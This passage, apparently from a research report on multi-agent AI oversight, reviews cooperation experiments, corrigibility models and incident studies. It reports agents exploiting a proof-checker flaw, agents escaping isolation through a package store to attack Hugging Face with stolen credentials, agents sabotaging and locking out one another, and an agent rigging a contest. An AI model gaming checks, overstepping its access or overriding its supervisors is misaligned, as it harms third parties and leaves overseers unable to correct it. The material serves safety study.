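Results also depend on the game. In CoopEval's stag hunt, which the averages leave out, the two forms of reputation did best, with 4.96 and 4.89 points out of a possible 5, compared with 4.33 for contracts and 3.67 for no mechanism. Players in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate, and a record can supply it. A simple public record may therefore be a better choice than a contract when checks are useful only if every overseer takes part.

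### Cooperating because the other agent is similar

Overseers that run on the same model may also check because each expects its copies to choose as it does. This expectation could also explain Sol's queries in Malenfant's full game. The reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence of what its copies will choose, but not under causal decision theory, because the agent's choice does not cause theirs.

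In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of that change had happened by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of cases, but went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

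The researchers also offer a formula for this kind of reasoning. Suppose each colleague follows an agent's change of mind with probability *b* and otherwise carries on as before. If all five overseers are skipping, an agent that starts to check can expect

0.6(1 + 4*b*) − 1 = 2.4*b* − 0.4,

which is above zero when *b* is more than 1/6. In the researchers' own games the threshold is 1/2, for both the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Yet the models cooperated much less in the public goods game, so the formula probably makes cooperation in larger groups look too easy.

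A more serious problem is that the source of the score made little difference to how most models behaved. Kundu and colleagues told them that it reflected agreement on moral dilemmas, expert knowledge, personality tests, random coin tosses or random die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely ignored the random scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%. Models also tended to judge one another as very similar after reading each other's explanations, even on an exam where their answers differed widely.

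When the researchers used similarity scores based on real comparisons, the result in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0.02 to 0.80, depending on the test and on who judged the similarity. They rank the best version alongside contracts, but that ranking compares their result in one game with CoopEval's average over four. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, CoopEval's results were 0.77 for repetition, 0.83 for mediation and 0.84 for contracts. Only one of the 16 similarity scores did better than repetition, although the two studies used different models.

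In shared oversight, the agents whose similarity makes them most willing to check may also be the most likely to miss the same faults.

### Paying to punish or reward

Unlike these mechanisms, the game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let language models give up something of their own to penalise another agent. Economists had earlier tried the same game on people.

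Seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Each group's contributions grow by 60%, and its members share the total equally. Every agent also gets another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group can spend these on one another, with each token buying either a reward of 1 or a fine of 3, while members of the other group keep theirs. An agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. The prompts do not tell the agents what to aim for.

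In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Joined sanctioning group | Free-rode | Pattern over 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | Rising |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | Rising |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | Rising |
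| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | Rising |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | Fixed |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | Fixed |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | Falling |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished. Llama matched the human contributions while using about 6 fines for every 100 rewards.

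Llama may have kept contributing for some reason other than the threat of punishment. When the researchers cut the effect of a fine from 3 tokens to 1, Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens, though this was a single run.

Fines can also destroy more than contributions add. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a fine destroys four tokens, one from the agent that imposes it and three from its target. At high effort, o3-mini's contributions should have raised each agent's earnings from 40 to about 47.5 tokens a round. Each agent earned only 37, so fines must have destroyed about 10.6 per agent. GPT-4o imposed no fines and earned the most of any model, 48.1, despite contributing less than Llama. A company that lets its overseers punish one another should therefore weigh the losses from punishment against the extra checks.

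### What the agents wrote when they stopped contributing

In the first round, one o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group, explaining that sanctions would encourage others to contribute. It contributed 10 tokens, but other members fined it so heavily that it lost about 11 tokens overall. In the next round it moved to the other group and contributed nothing. It later wrote that "free-riding is a viable strategy to maximize personal gains". The fines led it to leave the sanctioning group, which it could not have done if membership had been compulsory.

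o1-preview went back and forth. It left the sanctioning group for a guaranteed 40 tokens, returned after noticing that members who rewarded one another earned more, and left again when cooperation declined. At medium effort, an o3-mini agent gave 10 tokens in every round because everyone else did. This was stable, but the group never tried contributing more.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' explanations into categories. When choosing a group, the increasingly cooperative models and o1-mini both mentioned maximising their payoff about 94% of the time, but they differed in how they expected to do it. When explaining their contributions, the cooperative models appealed to fostering cooperation in 92% of cases and o1-mini in 28%. The explanations did not always match behaviour, since o1-preview once argued for contributing 20 tokens and then gave 10.

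The researchers conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily bring more cooperation and may undermine it. The comparison between models supports this, but average contributions rose with reasoning effort across the three o3-mini rows, which complicates the conclusion. The high-effort o3-mini figure and the o1-preview figure each come from a single run.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer ones in a public goods game and found that the gap between models with and without reasoning had largely disappeared, because both defected. But they prompted each model to maximise its own points, and the game had no fines or rewards, so the results don't show whether a newer model would join a sanctioning group or give up points to punish a colleague.

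### Learning whom to punish, and how hard

Punishing too readily wastes an agent's own resources, but never punishing invites defection. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents learn to recognise defection and then use a formula to punish it. These agents are small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models.

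Each agent first trains a second network to find the actions by another agent that would most reduce its own reward. Given what the agent observes and what the others are doing, the network assigns each action a probability, with more harmful actions getting higher ones. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.

Suppose an overseer can read a change, skim it or skip it, and the network assigns these actions probabilities of 15%, 35% and 50%. Skimming and skipping both have probabilities above one-third, so both count as defection. The fraction of the full penalty each receives is its probability divided by the highest of the three. Skipping gets the full penalty, and skimming gets 35/50, or 70% of it. The punisher's own loss shrinks in the same proportion.

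The chance of punishment depends on whether punishing has worked. The agent divides the past into periods and checks whether the colleague's defections fell from one period to the next. Then

chance of punishment = 1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed).

The agent starts by punishing all of a colleague's defections. If punishing that colleague failed in three of four periods, the agent punishes only a quarter of their later defections. A period in which defection was already rare does not count as a failure.

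Tang and colleagues first tried this on a public goods game with the same payoffs as the five overseers' game, where an overseer gains 0.4 by skipping a check. If each of the four colleagues imposes the same fine for skipping, that fine must exceed 0.1 to make contributing the better choice. The agents needed somewhat larger fines in training. They all learned to contribute when the fine was at least 0.3, even when imposing it cost the punisher 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they learned to do so only if the punisher's cost was 0.4 or less.

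The method also did well in four games set on a grid. In the snowdrift game, on which HOP was also tested, the group earned 119.6 of a possible 120 points, before deducting points for the use of punishment. With an untrained detection network, it earned 31.8. Fixing the chance of punishment at 100% hardly changed the result, because agents that respond to punishment soon do little that triggers it. Adapting the chance saved effort mainly against opponents that never changed their behaviour.

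These results support the idea that reliable punishment can teach agents to cooperate. They don't explain why an agent would choose to punish, because the formula determines when agents punish, so second-order free-riding cannot occur. When ordinary learning agents were given a punishing move and could choose when to use it, most failed to learn to use it effectively.

The detector would also misclassify overseers' actions, because it treats an action as defection when it lowers the observing agent's reward. Skipping a check on a harmless change lowers nobody's reward, so it would go unpunished. An honest report that the logistics agent had done careless work would lower that agent's reward, so the agent would learn to punish whoever reported it.

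### When nobody can see whether a check was proper

In CoopEval and in the sanctioning game, agents see exactly what the others did. The results depend heavily on this information, which overseers would rarely have. In CoopEval's public goods game, an agent that keeps its unit gains 0.5 once, but loses 2 on average if the others respond by permanently ceasing to contribute. The threat of that response therefore deters defection only if at least a quarter of defections are detected. If the five overseers played this game and noticed one skipped check in ten, the equilibrium that CoopEval relies on for repetition to work would not exist.

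Mediation has a different problem. A mediator could control whether agents do their checks only by reading the changes itself or closely supervising the reading, so the company would in effect have appointed a dedicated overseer.

Contracts did best in CoopEval partly because "contribute" was one of two labelled moves, which a contract could simply name. A contract for overseers has to define a proper check. An agent paid for opening a file can open it and ignore the contents, and one paid for tokens spent can read slowly without reading well. In the study by Huang, Tharas and colleagues, the contracts that could not mention effort had the same kind of gap.

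A contract could penalize agents for missing planted faults, because those misses can be verified. Suppose a careful reader finds 90% of them and a skimmer finds 40%, and skimming leaves an agent 0.4 units better off. If one change in 20 contains a planted fault, skimming raises the chance of missing one by 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. To deter skimming, the penalty for a miss must then be at least 0.4/0.025 = 16 units, eight times what an agent receives in a round when everyone checks. If one change in five contained a planted fault, a penalty of 4 units would be enough, but the agents would spend much of their time looking for faults the company had planted. Careful readers would sometimes be penalized too, since they still miss one planted fault in ten.

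Any of these mechanisms could also support collusion, so a contract that pays overseers for agreeing with one another would be worse than none.

### A test with hidden effort

Adding repetition, sanctions and contracts to the test on real work proposed earlier could settle much of this question. Reviews would use up each agent's own token budget, the prompts would not tell agents to maximise points, and the experimenter would again use planted faults to measure the result.

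The experimenter would randomly assign each group to one of five conditions: no mechanism, a public record of who reviewed what, fines after random re-reading, a contract that pays for logged reviews, or a contract that pays for finding planted faults. Where a mechanism depends on catching skipped reviews, every skipped review would be exposed in half the groups, and one in ten would be exposed in the other half. The faults used for payment would differ from those used to measure the result, to keep the comparison fair.

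The experiment also needs two control groups, one with a public record filled with random entries and one with an unenforced contract. Models cooperated when given random similarity scores, and Huang, Tharas and colleagues found that unenforced contracts could work about as well as enforced ones. If the control groups found as many faults as the groups with real records and enforced contracts, the effect would come from the wording, and it might disappear once agents learned that the wording had no consequences.

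The main result would be the number of faults found per token used, counting the tokens used for monitoring and punishment. If the contract for logged reviews produced more reviews but no more faults found, the agents would be responding to the contract, but the contract would define a check poorly. If fines and contracts worked when every skipped review was detected but failed when only one in ten was, CoopEval's ranking would not hold for oversight, and the company should spend money on detection before refining the penalties.

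## Whether agents respond to incidents they could ignore

Many incidents fall outside the duties assigned to any agent. For example, a payments agent issuing a refund might notice that a logistics agent has been altering its own logs. Nobody asked the payments agent to watch for this, and nobody would blame it for continuing with the refund. Testing whether agents would report such incidents is hard, because telling them to look for wrongdoing makes it one of their duties. Much of the evidence therefore comes from runs in which researchers were studying something else.

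### A swarm that caught its own cheats

In September 2026 Google DeepMind published a case study of a swarm, a large group of agents that work in parallel. The researchers wanted to see how such a group collaborates and had not planned to study cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

In one experiment, 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Some were simple and others were open problems. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a library to which the system added every accepted proof. They also had a feedback line for bugs and grievances, which they understood to go to the organisers. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that anyone who tried to bypass the checker would get no credit.

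*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agents had solved 37 problems in 57 minutes when one of them found a flaw in the checker that let worthless proofs pass. The system added these proofs to the library too, other agents copied the method, and 27 minutes later the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the prompt |
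| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it, and audited proofs, warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Worked on honest proofs until no problems were left |

The agents that did not notice the wrongdoing could not report it, so their silence is not evidence that they were unwilling to. Of the 38 that noticed, 24 (about 63%) objected without being asked, and 14 cheated. That is a far higher rate of objection than the volunteer's dilemma would predict, unless objecting had no downside for them.

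Some agents went to a lot of trouble to respond. An agent called prover-beta audited the library, told three colleagues that they had been swindled, demanded disqualifications and wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored order. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board, reported it to the organisers and quit. Prover-phi suspected that the exercise was a test of the agents' alignment, so its protest is weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought nobody was watching.

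### What honesty cost

Each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof passed, and coming second earned nothing. If the cheating agents took the last 34 problems at a steady pace over 27 minutes, in random order, an honest agent that needed another 20 minutes at the start of that period had only a 26% chance (7 minutes out of 27) of submitting its proof before someone else took the problem. Each additional agent that cheated left the honest ones less time.

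The converts also had reason to doubt the prompt's warning. One wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff" after seeing false proofs pass without consequences. Suppose an agent is at first 90% sure that the organisers will enforce the rule, and expects them to catch half of all false proofs if they do. After seeing five false proofs accepted, it should be only 22% sure. The converts' conclusion was reasonable and, in this run, correct. According to Clark, some gave up on honest work only after cheats had repeatedly taken problems they were still proving.

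The same scoring rule gave the whistleblowers a reason to complain. If the organisers had struck out the false proofs and reopened the problems, as prover-phi demanded, honest agents would have had another chance at the credit. The 63% therefore measures how often agents objected to cheating that harmed them, and they might object less often to something that harmed only a stranger.

Reporting and cheating also overlapped. At least two of the agents that switched to cheating sent the organisers suggestions for fixing the flaw.

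### Complaints that nobody read

The researchers read the complaints on the feedback line only after the run, so the complaints had no effect on it. They are still good evidence that the agents were willing to respond, because the agents thought they were writing to someone who could help. The whistleblowers could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. They could withhold their own work, but that only left more of the problems to the agents that cheated.

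A prompt reply might have kept some converts honest, since any sign that the organisers were reviewing the proofs would have been evidence against a bluff. But a person who checked the complaints every half hour could easily have missed the whole episode. A company with fast agents therefore needs a safeguard that works before a person arrives, such as withholding credit for a disputed proof until someone has looked at it.

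The Next Web reports that the researchers drew on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. They propose giving swarms rules that members help make and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. But cheats would have these powers too, so if any agent could strike out a proof, a cheat could strike out an honest rival's.

Requiring several objections to suspend a proof would help. With a threshold of 15, the 24 whistleblowers could have stopped the false proofs, and the 14 cheats could not have blocked honest ones. But nobody could have known the right threshold in advance, and the whistleblowers would have had only minutes to gather the objections.

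The library that spread the cheating also let honest agents discover it. The Indian Express quotes the researchers as arguing that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, so developers should provide channels that people can audit.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face said about it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found one another through a shared store of software packages, which they used as a message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

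These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Many agents given such a task looked for a way to fool the scoring system instead. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in.

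The agents often recognised that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents objected. One decided that another's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another left Hugging Face's running machines alone out of ethical concern but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had asked obeyed. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack.

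Agents on the board could restrain one another, at least over single steps. They had conventions for vetoing a plan or putting it on hold, and often followed them. The conventions sometimes failed, as when one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

None of the agents told a person. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans and found between three and six, fewer than one in 200. Some of these thought it was not their task. Others saw no way to do it, and one wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way. Some took their concerns to the board, as if it were the proper authority. One agent that found a private key in a log called for urgent containment, but only to the other agents.

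### Whether a report would have helped

An agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. A report from any one of the 700 agents could have alerted OpenAI up to nine days earlier.

Someone would still have had to act on a warning. OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report on the incident. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package store with administrator rights. OpenAI fixed that weakness and resumed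 the tests two days later, when the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand how significant the message board was.

The people who first saw the signs were in a similar position to DeepMind's whistleblowers. They could see something was wrong, but their observations did not reach anyone who could both understand them and halt the work. A reporting line for agents would have the same weakness unless whoever receives the reports can stop a run.

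### Why private cost does not explain the silence

Many of these agents gave up a great deal for one another, although the pessimistic theory predicts that agents will stay silent because reporting leaves the reporting agent worse off. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs but produce information for the rest. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated before concluding, "Sacrifice rational." METR did not notice any agents trying to free-ride on the others' work.

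The sacrifices were sometimes smaller than they look, because many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. But the effort of writing a report is unlikely to have deterred agents that accepted the end of their run to help colleagues. Fear of discovery is also a poor explanation for not reporting, since the agents rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

Loyalty fits the facts better. A report would have ended a project that the agents hoped would help them all, and the victim was a company that was not represented on the board. The overseer described earlier, which cared about its colleagues but not customers outside the group, had the same reason to keep quiet.

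### Two swarms that differed in almost everything

DeepMind's agents had an official channel and OpenAI's did not, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that the channel is why DeepMind's agents spoke up.

| | DeepMind's swarm | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 95% an unreleased research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Channel between agents | Provided | Improvised against the rules |
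| Channel to people | A feedback line that nobody monitored | None that the agents knew of |
| Task | Hard, with credit for the first accepted proof | Often impossible |
| Effect of others' cheating on an honest agent | Took problems away from it | Offered it a way to pass |
| Duration | About an hour and a half | Several days |

In both swarms, agents could see what the others were doing and post objections for them to read, but OpenAI's agents had no obvious way to reach a person. METR's count suggests that this was not the whole problem, because almost none of the agents thought about reporting, and an agent that wanted to report would at least have thought about it. But an agent that never had anyone to tell during its training might not think of telling anyone later, so the lack of a channel could also explain why so few thought about reporting.

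Task pressure is just as plausible an explanation. The DeepMind agents could make progress honestly until others began to cheat, and they then lost credit because of the cheating, so it was in their interest to complain. An OpenAI agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so it benefited from its colleagues' misconduct and had a reason to stay silent.

The agents' training also differed. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and that some of this training took place while earlier agents were using an improvised board. It also ran the tests without the safeguards and system prompts used in its products. A researcher told METR's team that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, which may have led them to treat requests on the board as instructions. The few agents that ran on GPT-5.6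 Sol, a public model, also joined in, but agents running on the research model had already built the board.

The counts cover different kinds of population. DeepMind's percentages describe the entire swarm, while METR's transcripts come from the small minority of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents that found the board, often while looking for a way to cheat. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. METR warns that Sol tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about, so the search may have missed some objections or misjudged their seriousness.

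*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the attack with an earlier incident in which other OpenAI agents, which were supposed only to read the web, made about 17,000 edits to a disused German wiki to share answers. In both cases, some agents declined to join or challenged the others. But Simon points out that the two incidents share a development context, so they don't count as separate replications.

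DeepMind's researchers saw the same behaviour in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, though the runs shared the same basic design. Nobody has rerun the Hugging Face case with a reporting line added. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident in similar situations, and ideally to test the effect of removing parts of the training data. METR's team could not query the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

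### Agents with the power to act

Unlike DeepMind's whistleblowers, the three copies of Claude that had to rewrite one program in three different languages could lock one another out of the shared server. Their conflict also came from their instructions, so no agent could properly resolve it alone.

Anthropic let each episode run for four hours. It counted a conflict as ended by force if one agent revoked the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stand down or otherwise settle the matter. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached a truce less often than Mythos 5 and left dozens of runs unresolved at the end. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were resolved within two hours. In some runs with the two Mythos models, the agent that had locked out the others let them back in before the truce.

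These agents acted readily, but they did so because they wrongly believed their colleagues were saboteurs. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access. It called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against the possibility that the conflict might never end. An overseer that can lock out a suspect will sometimes lock out an innocent colleague, which is a reason to give it powers that are easy to reverse.

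Agents asked for a human mainly after they had stopped fighting, often after a long period of sabotaging one another. In many of the truces, they worked out that their instructions conflicted, removed their hostile code, left written apologies and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent reported its own misconduct with a disguised background program, writing, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." If the agents had told a person about the conflict at the outset, that person could have settled it by choosing a language.

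Agents made some truces without consulting their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust, one of the three languages, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. Its version won, and the other agents gave up the work their users had asked for. No user had agreed to the contest. A corrigible agent, one willing to wait for human approval and accept correction, would have asked first. If the five teams' agents settled their disputes this way, a team might learn only later that its agent had bargained away its request.

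### When the prompt offers a way to call a human

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents that each had to fix a real software fault. One of the tests the software had to pass contradicted the correct behaviour, and the agent could satisfy it only by editing the test, which the prompt prohibited. The agent could always escalate to a human, refuse or stop, which were among the seven kinds of action the prompt permitted.

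The table combines all the runs in which an agent worked alone. One version of the prompt did not specify what to do about a faulty test, and the other included an instruction to stop if the agent found one.

| Model | Called a human when the prompt left it open | Called a human when the prompt said to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 of 53 | 6 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 of 37 | 0 of 17 |
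| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 53 | 0 of 14 |

All the agents had the same way to reach a person, so something else must explain the differences between models. The wording of their instructions also had a large effect. Telling agents to stop, as a developer might for safety, nearly eliminated calls for help, because the agents stopped and did nothing else.

In 104 runs, Zhang told the agent that another agent had already edited the test, and no model copied the edit. Being told this seemed to make some models more likely to call a human. When the prompt left the response open, Gemini called a human in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 4 of 8 when it wasn't told about another agent. These numbers are small, and some calls may have been about the faulty test rather than the other agent's conduct.

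Sol's restraint contrasts with its part in the Hugging Face attack. Zhang's agents had only a sentence about one colleague's misconduct and gained little by imitating that colleague. The agents in the July attack saw hundreds of colleagues at work and received requests from them.

Zhang also put agents into teams of three with a shared message board. Teams of three Sol agents called a human ten times in 21 episodes, but all ten calls were about a broken tool in a single episode. Teams that combined Sol, Fable and Gemini called 23 times in 21 episodes. A team may therefore need only one model that readily calls for help in order to report an incident, provided the others don't talk it out of reporting.

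### An experiment on willingness and channels

The probability that an agent's report reaches someone is the product of three others:

Pr(report arrives) = Pr(notices) × Pr(tries to report, if it notices) × Pr(gets through, if it tries).

In DeepMind's swarm, the first was 38% and the second about 63%, counting warnings to other agents as attempts, but nobody was monitoring the channel. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew what was happening, yet almost none tried to tell a person. An experiment would have to vary the channel and measure attempts separately from successes.

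In one possible experiment, five agents would work on a shared platform, each on its own task. One would follow a script and at a set moment do something plainly forbidden, such as copying a customer's private files. The evidence would appear in a log that the other four have to read for their own work, so the experimenter could tell which had seen it. The prompts would contain nothing about watching colleagues.

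Some groups would have no reporting tool. Others would have one that the platform's manual describes but the prompt does not mention. In the remaining groups, the prompt would list the tool with a neutral description, such as "for questions and faults", to avoid hinting at wrongdoing. In half of these groups, the tool would return an error. An agent that tries to use the broken tool shows that it is willing to report. The experimenter would also record whether the agent then looks for another way to report, which none of the agents in the Hugging Face case did.

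If attempts to report were rare without a tool but common when the prompt listed one, the missing channel would be the main obstacle. If attempts stayed rare even with a listed tool, a company would gain little by adding a reporting channel and would need to change the agents' instructions or training. If agents used the listed tool but seldom found the one in the manual, the company would need to mention the tool in the prompt.

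The experimenter should also vary who loses from the misconduct. In some groups, it would set back the other agents' tasks, as in DeepMind's swarm. In others, it would harm only a customer. In a third set, it would harm the customer but help the agents, just as agents hoped to benefit from the attack on Hugging Face. In a fourth set, the scripted agent would do something odd but authorised, so that the experimenter can measure false accusations.

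Because agents in a group influence one another, the experimenter should count groups rather than individual agents. About 60 groups per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of groups that try to report. A developer could repeat the experiment on the same model before and after training it to collaborate, to test one of the explanations the Hugging Face case leaves open. If agents reported only misconduct that set back their own work, a company could not rely on them to protect its customers, however good its reporting line was.

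## Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group

Since models differ so much, a company could test each candidate overseer alone and use only those that read changes properly, report misconduct and wait for a human when in doubt. But this is enough only if agents that behave well alone also behave well in a group.

### Why an agent would wait for permission

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an agent's willingness to defer to a person in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human supervisor, who either approves the action or switches the agent off. The action is worth *u* to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The supervisor knows *u* but makes mistakes, approving the action with probability

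1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the supervisor approves 73% of actions worth 1 and 27% of actions worth −1.

The agent is unsure of *u*. Suppose its belief follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

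With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects a gain of 0.48 will wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 on average. An agent that expects a gain of 0.6 will act without asking, and one that expects a loss of 0.6 will switch itself off. An agent benefits more from the supervisor's knowledge when the agent is less certain and the supervisor makes fewer mistakes.

### Two agents and one supervisor

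Agrawal and colleagues then give the supervisor several agents, each with its own action. The agents all choose at the same time, without communicating. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without random choices, each agent finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off.

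Suppose the payments and logistics agents each want to change an unrelated part of the platform, so that both changes together are worth *u*₁ + *u*₂. The supervisor's choice among the four possible outcomes then reduces to two separate decisions. Whatever the logistics agent does adds the same amount to each of the payments agent's options, so it cannot affect which one is best. When effects are additive, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if each of its members is.

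When effects are not additive, an agent has to consider how much its action changes the outcome given what the others do. In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 and earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 for both. The manager supervising them has β = 1. Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

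The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with agent 1's estimate first. Launching means overriding the manager's off switch.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

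If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then raises its own estimate from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, which would lower its estimate from −0.10 to −0.18. Both agents launching is the only equilibrium, though each expects the firm to earn more if both wait.

If agent 1 waits, it lets the manager run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's own launch changes the firm's earnings by 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. Agent 1 estimates that this change has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is therefore only 0.16, so agent 1 launches.

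### One objective, different beliefs

These agents have no private costs or rewards. Both want the firm to earn as much as possible, and both receive the same true payoff. They override the manager only because they disagree about which campaign is better. Giving all overseers the same objective removed the incentive to shirk in the public goods game, but it would not help here.

One objection is that sensible agents would not keep disagreeing like this, because each knows that the other is optimistic about its own campaign and should take that as evidence. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly hold different estimates of the same thing. Two copies of one model that shared their information honestly might therefore come to agree. Agrawal and colleagues hold beliefs fixed and leave the effect of learning open.

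But disagreement isn't essential either. In another of their examples, two actions are worth 0.15 more together than separately. Suppose both agents agree that each action is worth 0.4 on average, with σ and β still equal to 1. Each agent would wait if the other were switched off. But if one acts, the other's action is worth 0.55, which is above the limit, so it acts too. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, even though the agents share every belief and goal.

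A more reliable supervisor would help, because neither agent could expect to lose by waiting if the manager never made mistakes. In the advertising example, the equilibrium in which both launch disappears once the manager approves at least 83% of actions worth 1 (β below 0.625). A company could also schedule changes so that their effects are nearly additive, for instance by not letting two agents restart connected services at the same time.

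The advertising equilibrium depends on a gain of 0.02, and nobody has tested the prediction on language models. But Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with several other ways of combining payoffs, and regard the additive case as the exception. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), studied simpler two-agent versions, including one in which only a defender against cyberattacks has to be corrigible.

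### Teams that do worse than one of their members

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both with the given patients. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not talk to one another.

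With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team of its copies would do on another.

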